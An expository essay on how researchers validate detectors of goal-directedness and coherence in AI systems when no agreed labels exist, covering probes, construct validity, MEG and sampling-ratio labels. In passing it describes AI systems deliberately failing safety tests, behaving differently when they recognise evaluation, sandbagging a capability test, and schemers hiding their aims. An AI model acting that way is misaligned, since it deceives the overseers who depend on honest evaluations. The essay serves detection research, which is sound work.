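# Validating detectors of goals and coherence in AI systems when no agreed labels exist

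## What a detector of goals or coherence is, and what validating it requires

A detector of goals or coherence is a classifier that takes in information about an AI system, such as its weights or the numbers it computes while running, and outputs whether, or how strongly, the system pursues a goal or acts coherently. Goal-directedness is, roughly, how well the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. Coherence is, roughly, how far a system's choices fit together as the pursuit of consistent ends. Researchers normally validate a classifier by comparing its outputs with answers they already know to be correct. Nobody has such answers for goal-directedness or coherence, because researchers dispute the exact definition of both.

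Interest in detectors comes from AI safety. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from the worry that a very capable system could pursue a goal its developers never intended, and notes that this presupposes the system is goal-directed. Researchers disagree about whether future systems will be goal-directed. Some think any sufficiently capable AI will come close to maximising one consistent utility function; others think current training methods make that implausible. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a 2024 post from the same project, describes this debate as speculative and often unproductive. Its long-term goal is a "coherence evaluation" that would let developers measure a frontier model's coherence throughout training and stop training once coherence reached a certain level.

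A system's behaviour can be misleading evidence of its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A system that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the skill, and a system with an unintended goal may behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that serves the goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, adds that models can recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Researchers therefore examine the internals of these systems.

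### An easy case: is this sentence in French?

When a language model processes text, each layer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the list for one token at one layer has 2,880 entries. A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a prediction. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions match the labels on a set of examples. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out examples, which were not used in training.

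Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, did this for five languages, with 5,000 training sentences and 2,500 validation sentences in each. Their probes predicted a sentence's language from the activations at its last token. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model, accuracy on French was 20% before the first layer, the same as guessing among five languages, and 99.7% after it.

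There is little reason to doubt what that number means, because the labels came with the sentences and any reader of French can check them. Someone who suspects that the probe only detects accented letters can write French sentences without accents, whose correct label is still known, and see whether the accuracy drops.

### The hard case: is this system pursuing a goal?

Most work on this question begins in small artificial worlds. Arghal and colleagues use a square grid with walls, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a marked square. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such a world with a set of states (here, the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. In this grid, each move has a certain outcome, and moving into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A reward function assigns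 a number to each state or move, such as 1 for reaching the marked square and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. For example, part of a policy might be "in the top row go right, in the last column go down". An optimal policy collects the most reward possible in that world.

Being optimal for some reward function is not enough to make a policy goal-directed. As *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* notes, every policy is optimal for some reward function over states and actions. We can construct one for any policy by assigning a reward of 1 to each move it makes and 0 to every other move. By this standard, even an agent that paces between two cells forever would count as goal-directed.

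Training a goal probe the way Kim and Lee trained a language probe would require a few thousand examples marked "pursuing a goal" and a few thousand marked "not". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists a labelling function, a rule that assigns the right answer to each example, among the things probing requires. It also names the need for carefully chosen data on well-defined concepts as one of the method's two main challenges. Such a rule exists for French sentences, but for goals researchers have had to use labels that record something other than goals.

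### Three things a label can record

**Facts about the task.** Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids and trained probes to predict from its activations whether each cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small nonlinear probe got around 70% of cells right. It found the goal cell in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, though it tended to mark neighbouring cells as well. The labels are certain because the experimenters built the grids, but they describe the grid, not what the model is pursuing. A model asked only to describe the maze might well represent the goal cell too, without trying to reach it.

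Another of their experiments shows that an agent can be drawn towards something other than the marked goal, which a "goal cell" label does not capture. They placed a key in the grid that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues use these probes as evidence of how the model represents its surroundings, not as goal detectors. They then ask whether the model's moves make sense given that representation. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid decoded from the activations. They think this suggests that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from the lack of a goal. That interpretation is sensible, but the comparison assumes in advance which square the model is trying to reach.

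**Origin labels** record how a system was made. Xu and Rivera trained all their detectors on such labels. The first labels recorded how each policy was generated (purely at random, or by solving for a randomly drawn reward function), and later ones recorded which loss was used to fine-tune a language model. One version of Llama-2-7B learned from every token of its training text, and another learned from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per sequence, to imitate sparse reward. Origin labels are also certain, because the researchers did the training, but they establish only a system's history. Treating them as ground truth requires assuming that systems with this history have the property and that the comparison systems lack it, or at least have less of it.

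**Whether the system has the property.** This label is the only ground truth for a detector of goals or coherence, and nobody has it, partly for conceptual reasons. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use the stock example of a mouse that walks through a maze to some cheese. The mouse's goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. If the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, so aimless wandering is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

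Even if one rejects that conclusion, there are still no agreed labels, because the same agent may be labelled differently under different definitions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as performance relative to capability. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, so one that builds a mediocre tower because it measures blocks badly can still score 1. Xu and Rivera define goal-directedness by how readily a policy arises as near-optimal for many reward functions, preferably sparse ones, and the same agent might do poorly on that measure. Both definitions are reasonable, and more data on the agent will not settle how to label it until somebody chooses between them.

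### The circle

In their discussion of limitations, Xu and Rivera write that it is hard to establish a ground truth outside toy examples. They also do not want a classifier that merely tracks how well a policy performs, because that would assume that policies trained in a certain way are goal-directed, which is "the hypothesis that we are trying to test".

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training on sparse reward produces goal-directed systems. She trains fifty systems on sparse reward and fifty on dense reward, labels the sparse ones "goal-directed", trains a detector on most of them, and finds that it classifies the rest with 95% accuracy. This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but not that sparse reward produces goals, because she assumed that when she wrote the labels. She would have got the same 95% if sparse training had left some other trace and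 no goals. Xu and Rivera note, for example, that their classifiers might end up measuring "how much" a policy was trained.

A detector's poor score is also hard to interpret without ground-truth labels. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as support for their view that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But they concede that the classifier may have been the wrong kind for the job. Separating these explanations would require a case where a readable goal is known to be present, which again means having a ground-truth label.

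In a small enough world, this circularity can be avoided. Xu and Rivera define a policy's goal-directedness by how much likelier one method of generating policies is to produce it than another, so labels recording which method produced each policy are informative about the property by construction. It is still unclear whether a property defined this way should be called goal-directedness. They also acknowledge that the approach gets weaker with scale, because in larger settings they replace exact sampling with training runs and the metric becomes increasingly approximate. Another way to try to get labels without the circularity is to plant a known goal in a model.

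### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem with tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. Such tests need construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies this idea to language models that grade other models' output. It distinguishes measuring a construct from merely correlating with it, and follows the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores and not to the instrument alone. The same detector scores can therefore be valid when interpreted as "this model learned from a sparse loss" but invalid when interpreted as "this model pursues a goal".

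High accuracy on held-out examples does not establish construct validity, and Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, has a short proof. Let T be 1 if an example has the target property and 0 if not. Let N be 1 or 0 for some nuisance, a different attribute that may go along with T. Compare a score that equals T with a score that equals T plus a fraction of N, say half:

| T | N | Score A = T | Score B = T + 0.5N |
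|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every example that has the property above every example that lacks it, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. AUROC is a common measure of accuracy, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. Yet score B changes when N changes and T stays fixed. The argument works for any fraction between 0 and 1.

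Klein also shows that this happens with real probes. One experiment used standard methods to build 70 linear probes on the model Qwen2.5-7B that distinguish biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.998, and 65 of the probes were statistically equivalent to it in accuracy. Klein then used biographies edited to change only the person's gender. The edit moved the occupation scores of those 65 probes by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe. When the training data no longer linked gender to occupation, the net shift mostly disappeared.

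Held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so they carry the same correlations. If every sparse-reward system in the collection is also less thoroughly trained, the held-out ones will be too, and a detector that responds only to undertraining will pass the held-out test. Klein could expose such a correlation because it was possible to change a surgeon's pronouns and check that the text still described a surgeon. The corresponding test for goals would be to train a system for longer and check that it still had, or still lacked, a goal, but that check already requires a definition of a goal and a way to apply it.

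Test data that is easy to classify can be a warning sign. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies probes that detect when a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer. Examples produced by instruction were the easiest to classify, with significant results in all seven models, but probes trained on them did not transfer to either kind of case that annotators had marked as unfaithful. Probes trained on messier examples, in which a hint had swayed the model, did transfer in some settings. These transfer tests relied on annotated cases of unfaithful reasoning, whereas goals and coherence have no agreed labels to test against.

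Xu and Rivera also offer transfer as evidence. Their language model detector, trained on models fine-tuned on one set of mathematics problems, still separated sparse from dense training in models fine-tuned on another. This rules out a detector that had memorised something about the first problem set, but not one that responds to a side effect of the sparse loss, because that side effect would also appear in models trained with the sparse loss on the second set. Xu and Rivera themselves raise a similar possibility, that the classifier has fitted peculiarities of the fine-tuning process.

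A probe can also find information that the model never uses, and Barez and colleagues give the example of leftovers from earlier processing. This hardly matters for a detector of French, but a goal has to guide the behaviour of whatever pursues it, so a goal detector that reads information with no influence on behaviour has found something other than a goal. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations one layer at a time at the kind of positions their probes had read, and the model's choice of moves did not change. Replacing activations across all layers at once did change the moves, but only when done at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the model's answer.

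## Choosing a definition that can be turned into labels

"Optimal for some reward function" is useless as a definition for labelling because every policy meets it. Any policy is optimal for a reward function that rewards only the moves that policy makes, and also for one that gives 0 for everything, since all policies then score the same. A test set labelled this way would have no negatives, so a detector that labelled every example positive would score 100% on it.

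Any workable definition must avoid this triviality problem. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) suggest either penalising complicated goals or considering only goals about something other than the system's own actions. Other proposals rule out immediate payoffs or, like Xu and Rivera's sampling ratio, compare how often a policy results from random reward functions with how often it arises by chance.

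### Penalising complicated goals

The contrived reward function above needs an entry for every state, so writing it down takes about as much space as writing down the policy. "Reach the marked square" takes four words and predicts a move in every cell. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues used this kind of contrast to compare two hypotheses about an observed system: that it is an agent pursuing some utility function (a rule that gives preferred outcomes higher numbers), or that it is just a device. As MacDermott and colleagues describe the method, it gives more prior weight to utility functions with short descriptions. It also assumes that an agent takes the best action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. Bayes' rule then gives the odds:

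P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = P(agent) / P(device) × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right ten times and goes towards the cheese every time. If ε is 0.2, a mouse that wants the cheese moves towards it with probability 0.9 each time, so it makes all ten moves with probability 0.35. A device that moves at random makes all ten with probability 0.001, so the evidence favours the agent by about 350 to 1. But a device with the fixed rule "move towards the smell" makes all ten with probability 1, so the evidence favours this device over the agent by almost 3 to 1. The method gives each system a probability, which a researcher can turn into a label by picking a threshold. The probability depends heavily on which devices the researcher considers and how much prior weight each one gets.

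Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, has proposed definitions of agency that, according to *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, combine how much utility a policy achieves, for some utility function, with how simple the policy is. Her earlier version measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the policy. Her later version allows any prior over policies. These definitions assume less about which reward functions are likely than the sampling ratio does, but both seem to be incomputable, because one requires an integral over all possible environments and the other requires a search over all utility functions and universal Turing machines. They may clarify what agency is, but they cannot be used to label policies until somebody finds a good approximation.

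### Ruling out immediate payoffs

The contrived reward function works because it can pay the agent for each move. In a comment on the same post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed taking that payment away. If an agent cares only about something far in the future, the value of its current state comes entirely from where it can go next. The values then satisfy a Bellman equation with no payoff term:

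V(state) = the maximum, over available actions, of the expected V(next state)

A policy passes the test if some assignment of values satisfies this equation and also makes the policy's choices the best ones. For example, an agent might pace forever between two cells, A and B, even though it could stay in either. Its move from A to B requires B to have the higher value, and its move back requires A to have the higher value. No assignment satisfies both, so the pacing agent fails this test, although it counted as goal-directed under the trivial definition.

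If A and B have equal value, the agent is indifferent between them and any move is consistent with the equation. Wentworth says that a nontriviality requirement would fix this loophole, but doesn't specify what form it should take. The form matters because an agent might be indifferent between A and B while caring about every other state.

A reply in the same thread turns the idea into a procedure for a region of the environment with several exits and no reward. The procedure tests whether the policy takes the shortest path to the exit it heads for. It also tests whether, for each pair of exits, there is a fixed number of steps, k, such that the policy prefers one exit unless the other is at least k steps closer, and whether these preferences add up to a consistent ranking of all the exits. A real policy will break some of these rules, so in practice the procedure would count contradictions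 and use a threshold to assign the label.

To run the check, a researcher needs to know the policy's action in every state and the environment's transition probabilities, but doesn't need to guess a goal. However, some policies that do have goals fail the check. Most people would say that a night guard who walks back and forth between two doors has a goal, but his goal is about what he does over time, and he fails for the same reason as the pacing agent.

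Ordinary reward functions have a related gap. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss a 2021 theorem about dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In any finite environment, at least one such division is impossible to express with a reward that depends only on the current situation. For example, suppose a robot passes through two rooms, can turn left or right in each, and its goal is to turn the same way both times. Left-left and right-right are acceptable, while left-right and right-left are not. A reward function assigns a number to each turn in each room. The two acceptable policies together collect each of the four numbers once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have equal totals, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. A researcher who creates goal-directed examples by drawing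 random reward functions will never draw this goal, although each of the policies may be optimal for some other goal.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming a goal improves those predictions over random guessing.

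They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a corridor, where cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate utility function is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it misses it.

The calculation covers every level of competence, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to count as having a goal. It models a mouse that wants the cheese as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more reliably. This policy is called "maximum entropy" because it is the most random one that achieves a given level of success.

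The β that best predicts this mouse is ln 2. It gives a weight of 2 to moving towards the cheese and ½ to moving away, so the predicted probability of moving towards it is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's actual moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a single two-way choice. In general:

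MEG = the maximum, over β, of the expected sum, over decisions, of [log π_β(action | state) − log(1 / number of actions)]

where π_β is the model policy for that β.

Searching over β also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utilities, which is arbitrary. If β stayed fixed at 1, doubling the payoffs from 1 and −1 to 2 and −2 would change the log-probability for the mouse that always succeeds from −0.13 to −0.018. With MEG, β halves when the payoffs double, so the score stays the same.

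A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such scores could be given a minus sign. The unsigned score may be better for a safety detector, since a system that reliably prevents an outcome is also pursuing something.

When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score over a chosen class of utility functions. If that class includes sufficiently flexible utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, and the measure is trivial again. In a grid, a researcher can avoid this by allowing only utility functions over positions. A language model's actions are the text it writes, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that measuring its goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful.

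"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. MEG fell towards 0 as policies became more random, both for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility function. Widening the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier and lowered MEG for the true reward, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and its behaviour therefore fit a utility function that rewarded only those squares.

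MEG is awkward as a source of labels for several reasons. Its maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a threshold chosen in one environment doesn't carry over to another. Computing the score requires running other policies in the environment, which may be intractable in large environments. With a flexible class of utility functions, such as neural networks, the search may miss the best function and give only a lower bound. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment.

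### Using one's capabilities

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese badly and still get a low MEG. The capability-relative score from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* corrects for this:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. A random pair gives 16 cm on average, and the best pair gives 18 cm. Because of measuring errors, the model would average only 17.5 cm even if it tried its best. If its towers actually average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 16) / (17.5 − 16) = 0.67.

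The 17.5 is the difficult number to obtain. To estimate it, the researchers first had the model do only the subtask of finding one block's height from noisy measurements, with no limit on how many it took, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made those errors and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information, and often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Motivational prompts helped only a little.

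This is the only definition here that separates a lack of effort from a lack of ability, but it works only for the goal the researchers assigned. A model that ignored the tower because it was pursuing something else would get the same low score as an aimless one. A model that deliberately measured badly in both the subtask and the full task would look incapable and could still score close to 1.

### Consistency of errors

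Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study coherence by looking at how models fail. They run a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct answer, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error, so it ranges from 0 (the model always fails in the same way) to 1 (its failures have no pattern).

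One of their benchmarks is SWE-bench, in which models fix real software problems and unit tests check the result. For a single test, the arithmetic over 30 runs works out like this:

| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, then, error-incoherence is the pass rate, so a model that nearly always passes gets a high score and one that never passes gets 0. A score of 0 could come from a model that consistently writes code for some purpose of its own, a model that cannot solve the problem, or a broken model that produces the same output every time. Low error-incoherence is therefore consistent with a model steadily pursuing a wrong goal, but is not evidence that it is doing so.

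The most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. Hägele and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The trend might have arisen because harder questions take longer, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than median reasoning had substantially higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy.

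The results for model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a function. The larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

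Averaging several answers also lowers the score. In tests with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. A label based on this measure would therefore depend on both the model and how it is used.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post from 2026, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It also disputes the paper's emphasis on model size, noting that error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions for Google's Gemma 3 models. In reply, one of the paper's authors argued that two of three experimental settings showed a clear positive relationship between incoherence and intelligence. This is weaker support than it sounds, because one of those two settings used the small imitation networks and the other was a survey of human opinion.

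The two sides are closer on the definition. The paper's side agreed that a model with one fixed answer counts as coherent, and that a deceptive schemer (a system that hides its aims until it can act on them) would show up as bias. In another reply, the paper's side suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: making few errors, and making errors that fit together within a single run. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

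### Asking people

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote the Hot Mess paper, ran this survey with 14 acquaintances who had research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, made up of AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and organisations. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

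For someone who needs labels, the more useful result is that the raters' coherence rankings differed widely, although their intelligence rankings were similar. Sohl-Dickstein writes that this disagreement should make us suspicious of what the coherence question measured.

The wording of the question is a likely cause. Sohl-Dickstein phrased it in three ways: whether a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, whether its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and whether it avoids undermining itself. A comment on the critical post argues that these phrasings can give different answers. A thermostat has one simple aim and Google has many complicated ones, so the thermostat ranks as more coherent on the first two. But having many aims is different from undermining oneself, as a person does by repeatedly making and abandoning the same resolution. Raters may also mistake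 their own ignorance for the entity's incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but look less so because we understand less of their behaviour.

Averaging the six rankings gives a fairly stable order, but that order may combine several different concepts. Sohl-Dickstein recommends asking raters to compare two entities at a time, and varying the definition to see how their answers change. That seems right, and it would let researchers use human judgements to compare definitions as well as to produce labels.

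### Is there anything objective to label?

If Rajcic and Søgaard are right that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, better formulas will not help. Some of their objections are technical. For example, aimless behaviour looks like determined pursuit when the maze has no cheese, when the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, and when the mouse is a stone.

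Every behaviour is optimal for a utility function that the system cannot affect, so a label that means "behaves optimally" would apply to any system. MEG avoids this problem because, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, a system scores 0 for any such utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the maximum score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it does no harm for labelling, since a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

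They are less sure that the proof covers the black hole, where the mouse does make choices, but the calculation gives the same answer there. If both moves have the same expected utility, the model policy is random for every β and predicts no better than guessing.

They also suggest that measuring goal-directedness relative to capability could handle the stone and the black hole. This would help with an agent that has little influence, but if an agent has no influence, its performance at full capability equals random performance, and the formula for GD divides by zero. It is sensible to leave such examples out of the test set.

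Their objection about granularity, that the mouse's goal could be broader or narrower than getting cheese, is harder to answer. An observer cannot tell two versions of a goal apart from behaviour in an environment where the difference never affects the best move. This happened in CliffWorld, where an agent trained to reach any of several squares looked as if its goal were only the nearest one. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG for the intermediate state is at least as high as for the outcome, which makes ends hard to tell from means.

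Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by changing the environment. Abel and Ho describe how psychologists separate goals from habits in rats by moving the water in a maze. They take it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops going to the old location, because the rat has combined what it wants with new knowledge. Similarly, an experimenter could swap the cheese for a yellow block. Each test separates only some of the candidates, so it never identifies a unique goal. But granularity is mainly a problem for labels that specify which goal a system has. If a label covers only whether some goal in a stated class predicts the behaviour, several candidates can fit equally well without making the label wrong.

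Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the environment partly determines what a goal is. A mouse may learn to find cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. If the yellow things in its world were lemons instead, its internals would be the same, but it would no longer be seeking cheese. A detector that reads only activations must give the same answer in both worlds, so if the label is "seeks cheese", it will be wrong in one of them. A researcher can either choose a property that the internals determine, such as "seeks yellow things", or attach each label to a system in a particular environment, as MEG does.

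Labeling is harder still when the environment contains other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods for handling such loops become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. Labels from single-agent environments may not extend to these cases.

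Even if a score shows only how well a chosen model fits the system, as Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, there is still something to validate. The claim "Utility functions over position predict this agent's moves in these mazes better than chance" depends on a choice of goals and mazes, but two researchers who make the same choices will get the same answer, and can test it on moves they have not yet seen. Dennett himself justified talking about goals on the grounds that it helps with prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are amenable to using such measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and stay within suitable settings. The disagreement is therefore smaller than their title suggests, and is mostly about how far anyone may generalise from a score.

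### Which definition to use

The definitions differ in what they produce as well as in what they mean:

| Definition | What the researcher needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Observed behaviour, an environment model, prior weights | A probability for each system |
| Values without immediate payoff | The whole policy and the transitions | Pass or fail, or a count of contradictions, for each policy |
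| MEG | Behaviour, access to the environment, a goal or class of goals | A score relative to that goal or class |
| Use of capabilities | An assigned goal and results on subtasks | A score relative to that goal |
| Error-incoherence | Correct answers and many runs | A score for a model on a set of tasks |
| Human ranking | Raters | A position relative to the other entities |

Wentworth's check is the most appealing option for testing a detector in a small environment. It labels each policy without requiring anyone to name a goal, and when a policy fails, it produces a specific contradiction that one can inspect. Its weakness is that its rule about indifference is unfinished. The agent-or-device method also labels each system and copes better with imperfect behaviour, but its labels are only as good as its list of devices.

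MEG is the better choice when there is a particular goal, or a natural class of goals, to look for, and it can detect a goal even in a system that pursues it badly. Measuring the use of capabilities is better suited to testing whether a model is using its full capabilities on its task. Error-incoherence is a poor label for goal-directedness because a schemer and a broken model get the same score, but it helps predict how a model's failures will look. Human rankings are too inconsistent to train a detector on, but they can show that a formula no longer matches what people mean by the word.

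A researcher can use more than one definition. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* suggests that if coherence is a real concept, different definitions of it should pick out systems with similar properties. This is easy to check in a small environment by labelling the same policies under two definitions and counting how often the labels agree. If they agree on 70% of policies, a detector that perfectly matches the labels from one definition will be wrong on 30% of policies under the other.

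## Making labelled examples in small decision problems

The definitions so far are ways to score a finished policy. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto instead generate policies by methods they control and record which method produced each one. This lets them make as many labelled examples as they want without judging by inspection whether each policy is coherent. They measure coherence with the sampling ratio that Xu and Rivera later used for goal-directedness.

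The idea grew out of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), in which Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what an agent is likely to do when nobody knows its reward function. They put a probability distribution over reward functions and worked out how often each action is optimal. Suppose an agent can go left into a room where it must stay, or right into a hallway that leads to two rooms, where it can stay in either. If every place has a random reward and the agent cares about the long run, the best of the three rooms is on the right two times out of three, so going right is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. If the agent cares only about the next step, it compares the left-hand room with the hallway, and going right is optimal for only half of them. Far-sighted reward-seekers therefore have some habits in common whatever their goals, and a classifier might learn to recognise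 them.

### Generating the policies

The starting point is an MDP with states, actions and transitions but no reward function.

Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks an action at random for each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies, all equally likely.

Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a random number between −1 and 1 as the reward for each transition, then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The range is arbitrary because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

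Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) gives random rewards to k of the N transitions and 0 to the others, then picks an optimal policy. The number k is random, with every value from 1 to N equally likely.

USS is meant to favour simple goals, since a reward function with few non-zero entries is easier to specify. The preference is mild, because on average about half of the transitions still have a reward. Xu, Ngo and Soto considered much sparser rewards, but expected that with only one non-zero reward (k = 1) many policies would have a coherence of 0, because most policies are not optimal for any reward function that sparse. This is true when the reward is positive, but half the time it is negative, and then every policy that avoids that transition is optimal. Extreme sparsity therefore makes many policies count as optimal when they have no goal and only happen to avoid one transition.

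### Turning labels into a ratio

The score for a policy π, which Xu and Rivera call G, is

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

The denominator is easy to compute because UPS gives every policy the same probability, but the numerator is hard to estimate by counting. Any one policy is optimal for very few reward functions, so with a million policies a researcher could solve thousands of MDPs without seeing the policy of interest. Small changes in reward can also change which policies are optimal. If an agent can reach a reward by two equally good paths, a tiny change to the rewards along one path rules out about half of the policies that were optimal before.

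Xu, Ngo and Soto get around this by estimating the reverse probability. They imagine flipping a coin for each example, using URS for heads and UPS for tails, and labelling the resulting policy with the method used. They then train a classifier to output p, the probability that a given policy came from URS. By Bayes' rule,

p = ½ P(π | URS) / [½ P(π | URS) + ½ P(π | UPS)]

The halves cancel. The formula for 1 − p is the same except that it has P(π | UPS) on top, so dividing one by the other gives

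p / (1 − p) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = G(π)

An output of 0.5 means that G is 1, so the policy is equally likely under both methods. An output of 0.8 means that G is 4, and G grows without limit as p approaches 1. The same derivation works for comparing USS with UPS or URS.

The conversion from p to G assumes that the training set has equal numbers of UPS and URS policies. If it had two UPS policies for every URS policy, p / (1 − p) would equal G/2, and the researcher would have to double it to get G. The conversion also requires p to be an accurate probability, which is a stronger requirement than getting most of the labels right.

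A researcher can check this with almost no effort and without deciding what a goal is. If there are n policies, UPS produces each with probability 1/n, so the average value of G over UPS policies is the sum of (1/n) × P(π | URS) / (1/n) over all policies. The 1/n factors cancel, leaving the sum of P(π | URS), which is 1. The researcher can generate new UPS policies, convert the classifier's outputs to G, and see whether they average about 1. If the average is 5, the outputs are not usable as probabilities. The individual scores can still be wrong when the average is 1, and a few very large scores can make the average noisy.

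### A world with two states

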